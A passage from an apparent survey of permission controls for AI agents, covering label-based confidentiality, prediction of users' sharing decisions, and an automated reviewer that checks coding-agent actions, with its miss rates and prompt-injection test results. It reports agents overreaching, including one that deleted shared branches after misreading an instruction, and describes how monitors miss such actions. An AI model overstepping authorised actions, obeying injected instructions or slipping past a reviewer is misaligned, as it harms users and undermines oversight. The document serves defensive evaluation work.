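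GAAP blocked every attack in a test that used seven ways of trying to extract private data. Assuming that the user approved every disclosure, it completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent and 10% fewer on AgentDyn. Across the two benchmarks, it cost 2.9 times as much to run and took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. Some tasks failed because the model wrote instructions too early. In one, a shop asked the agent to enter a one-time code and try again, but the model had already ruled out a second attempt in its instructions.

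The guarantee covers only confidentiality. A prompt injection could still make the agent book the wrong flight, as long as no data went to an unapproved recipient. Stored decisions can also remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. GAAP identifies a file by its location, so if Alex lets Marco have a sales file in July and adds unpublished figures by hand in October, the July decision would apparently still let Marco have the file. The single-use permissions in Agent libOS avoid this by lapsing when the data changes, but then the user has to decide again.

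### Predicting the user's decision

A program could also guess the user's answer to a new request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data for tasks such as filing taxes or booking travel. They could always share, never share, or share or refuse just this once and be asked again next time. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

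People more often shared too much than too little. When they wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. They also chose "always" more often for requests about entertainment (56%) than for those about finance (22%).

The predictor combines two methods. One predicts a person's decisions from those of participants who gave similar answers. The other gives a language model the person's past decisions, along with details such as age group and attitude to privacy. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

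For comparison, a program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time, because the test data included only "always" and "never" answers, and 69% of those were "always". With no past decisions from the user, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than sharing everything. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, it reached 77.7%.

Some of the predictor's mistakes are more serious than others. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had answered with "never", which is about five wrongful disclosures in every 100 predictions. Wu and colleagues could raise the accuracy to 94.4% by acting only on confident predictions, but those made up just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the other three quarters.

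Leaving out the "ask me next time" answers probably also made the task easier. These were more than half of all answers, and in them people had explicitly declined to let the assistant decide. A predictor trained on past decisions will learn to overshare from people who overshare. Salerno and colleagues' warning that someone who approves repeatedly may only be tired also applies here.

### Review by a second model

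Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code, checks proposed actions against the user's request. It doesn't check low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval.

In its first report on the reviewer, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overreach. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the actions (95% interval about 0.3% to 0.5%) and missed 17% of the overreach cases. The miss rate is less certain because it rests on only nine missed cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%, so the sample can't distinguish a reviewer that misses one case in ten from one that misses one in four. The 52 cases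 also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The results show that the reviewer catches most of the overreach that people notice but still misses a meaningful share.

An independent test from April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate on tasks that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised.

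In newer figures that Anthropic published in August, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with professional testers, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. The reviewer and testers together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. These commands were clearly dangerous, so this was an easier test than the 52 cases.

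Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those that used the reviewer and 6.3% of those that used manual approval. Users may have chosen different modes for different work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and changes to the reviewer cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. In a prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with the reviewer on. But the average success rate without it was only 0.09%, or fewer than one success per 720 attempts, so this test shows little about what the reviewer adds. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the success rate was 19% without a similar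 reviewer and 6% with one.

An automated reviewer's false alarms also don't tire anyone. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At the rates in Anthropic's first report, the reviewer would stop about eight of them and wrongly block 40 harmless ones. A person who received those 48 alerts would learn that most were false, but when the reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries something else. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make the reviewer the default in most of its apps on individual and team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

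### Should fixed rules or people decide?

Microsoft argues that having people approve every consequential action scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. It would rather let fixed label rules decide and consult the user only about exceptions, such as a message that would reveal information to someone new. It prefers fixed rules mainly because they don't depend on the model's judgement.

Wang and colleagues argue that only people know what they intended. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify which changes are acceptable, and even a perfect model can't recover information that the user never gave. They cite research in which clarifying questions raised agents' task success by up to 74%. They also argue that whatever fools the agent may fool a model that checks it. All 21 of the separately built systems they discuss keep people involved, which they consider large-scale evidence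 that people are needed.

The last argument is weak because approval prompts are also the easiest safeguard to build. Anthropic has also made a second model the default since the survey, after testing it against people. Research on clarifying questions supports asking people what they want, which is different from asking them to allow a command. Clicking "allow" shows what someone intends only if they understood the request, and most of Anthropic's testers evidently didn't.

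But fixed rules also depend on people, since somebody first has to decide who may read the sales figures. Wang and colleagues count a rule that limits an agent to one folder as a direct expression of the user's intention. So the two sides disagree more about when people should decide than about whether they should. Deciding in advance works for stable preferences, such as who may have a passport number, but works badly when the answer depends on the details. People seem to sense this, since participants in both Wu's and Yan's studies mostly chose to be asked again.

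Label rules address attacks and leaks, so they don't catch an agent's honest mistakes. In one incident that Anthropic logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. If the agent had read only trusted text, a label check would have allowed the deletion.

Anthropic tuned its reviewer mainly for overreach and honest mistakes, so the two methods complement each other. But running both doesn't by itself reduce the requests that overpropagated taint produces. The reviewer could answer those requests for the user, a form of automatic endorsement. This would interrupt the user less often, but protection against injections would then depend on the reviewer's accuracy, and the labels would no longer provide the firm guarantee that justified them.
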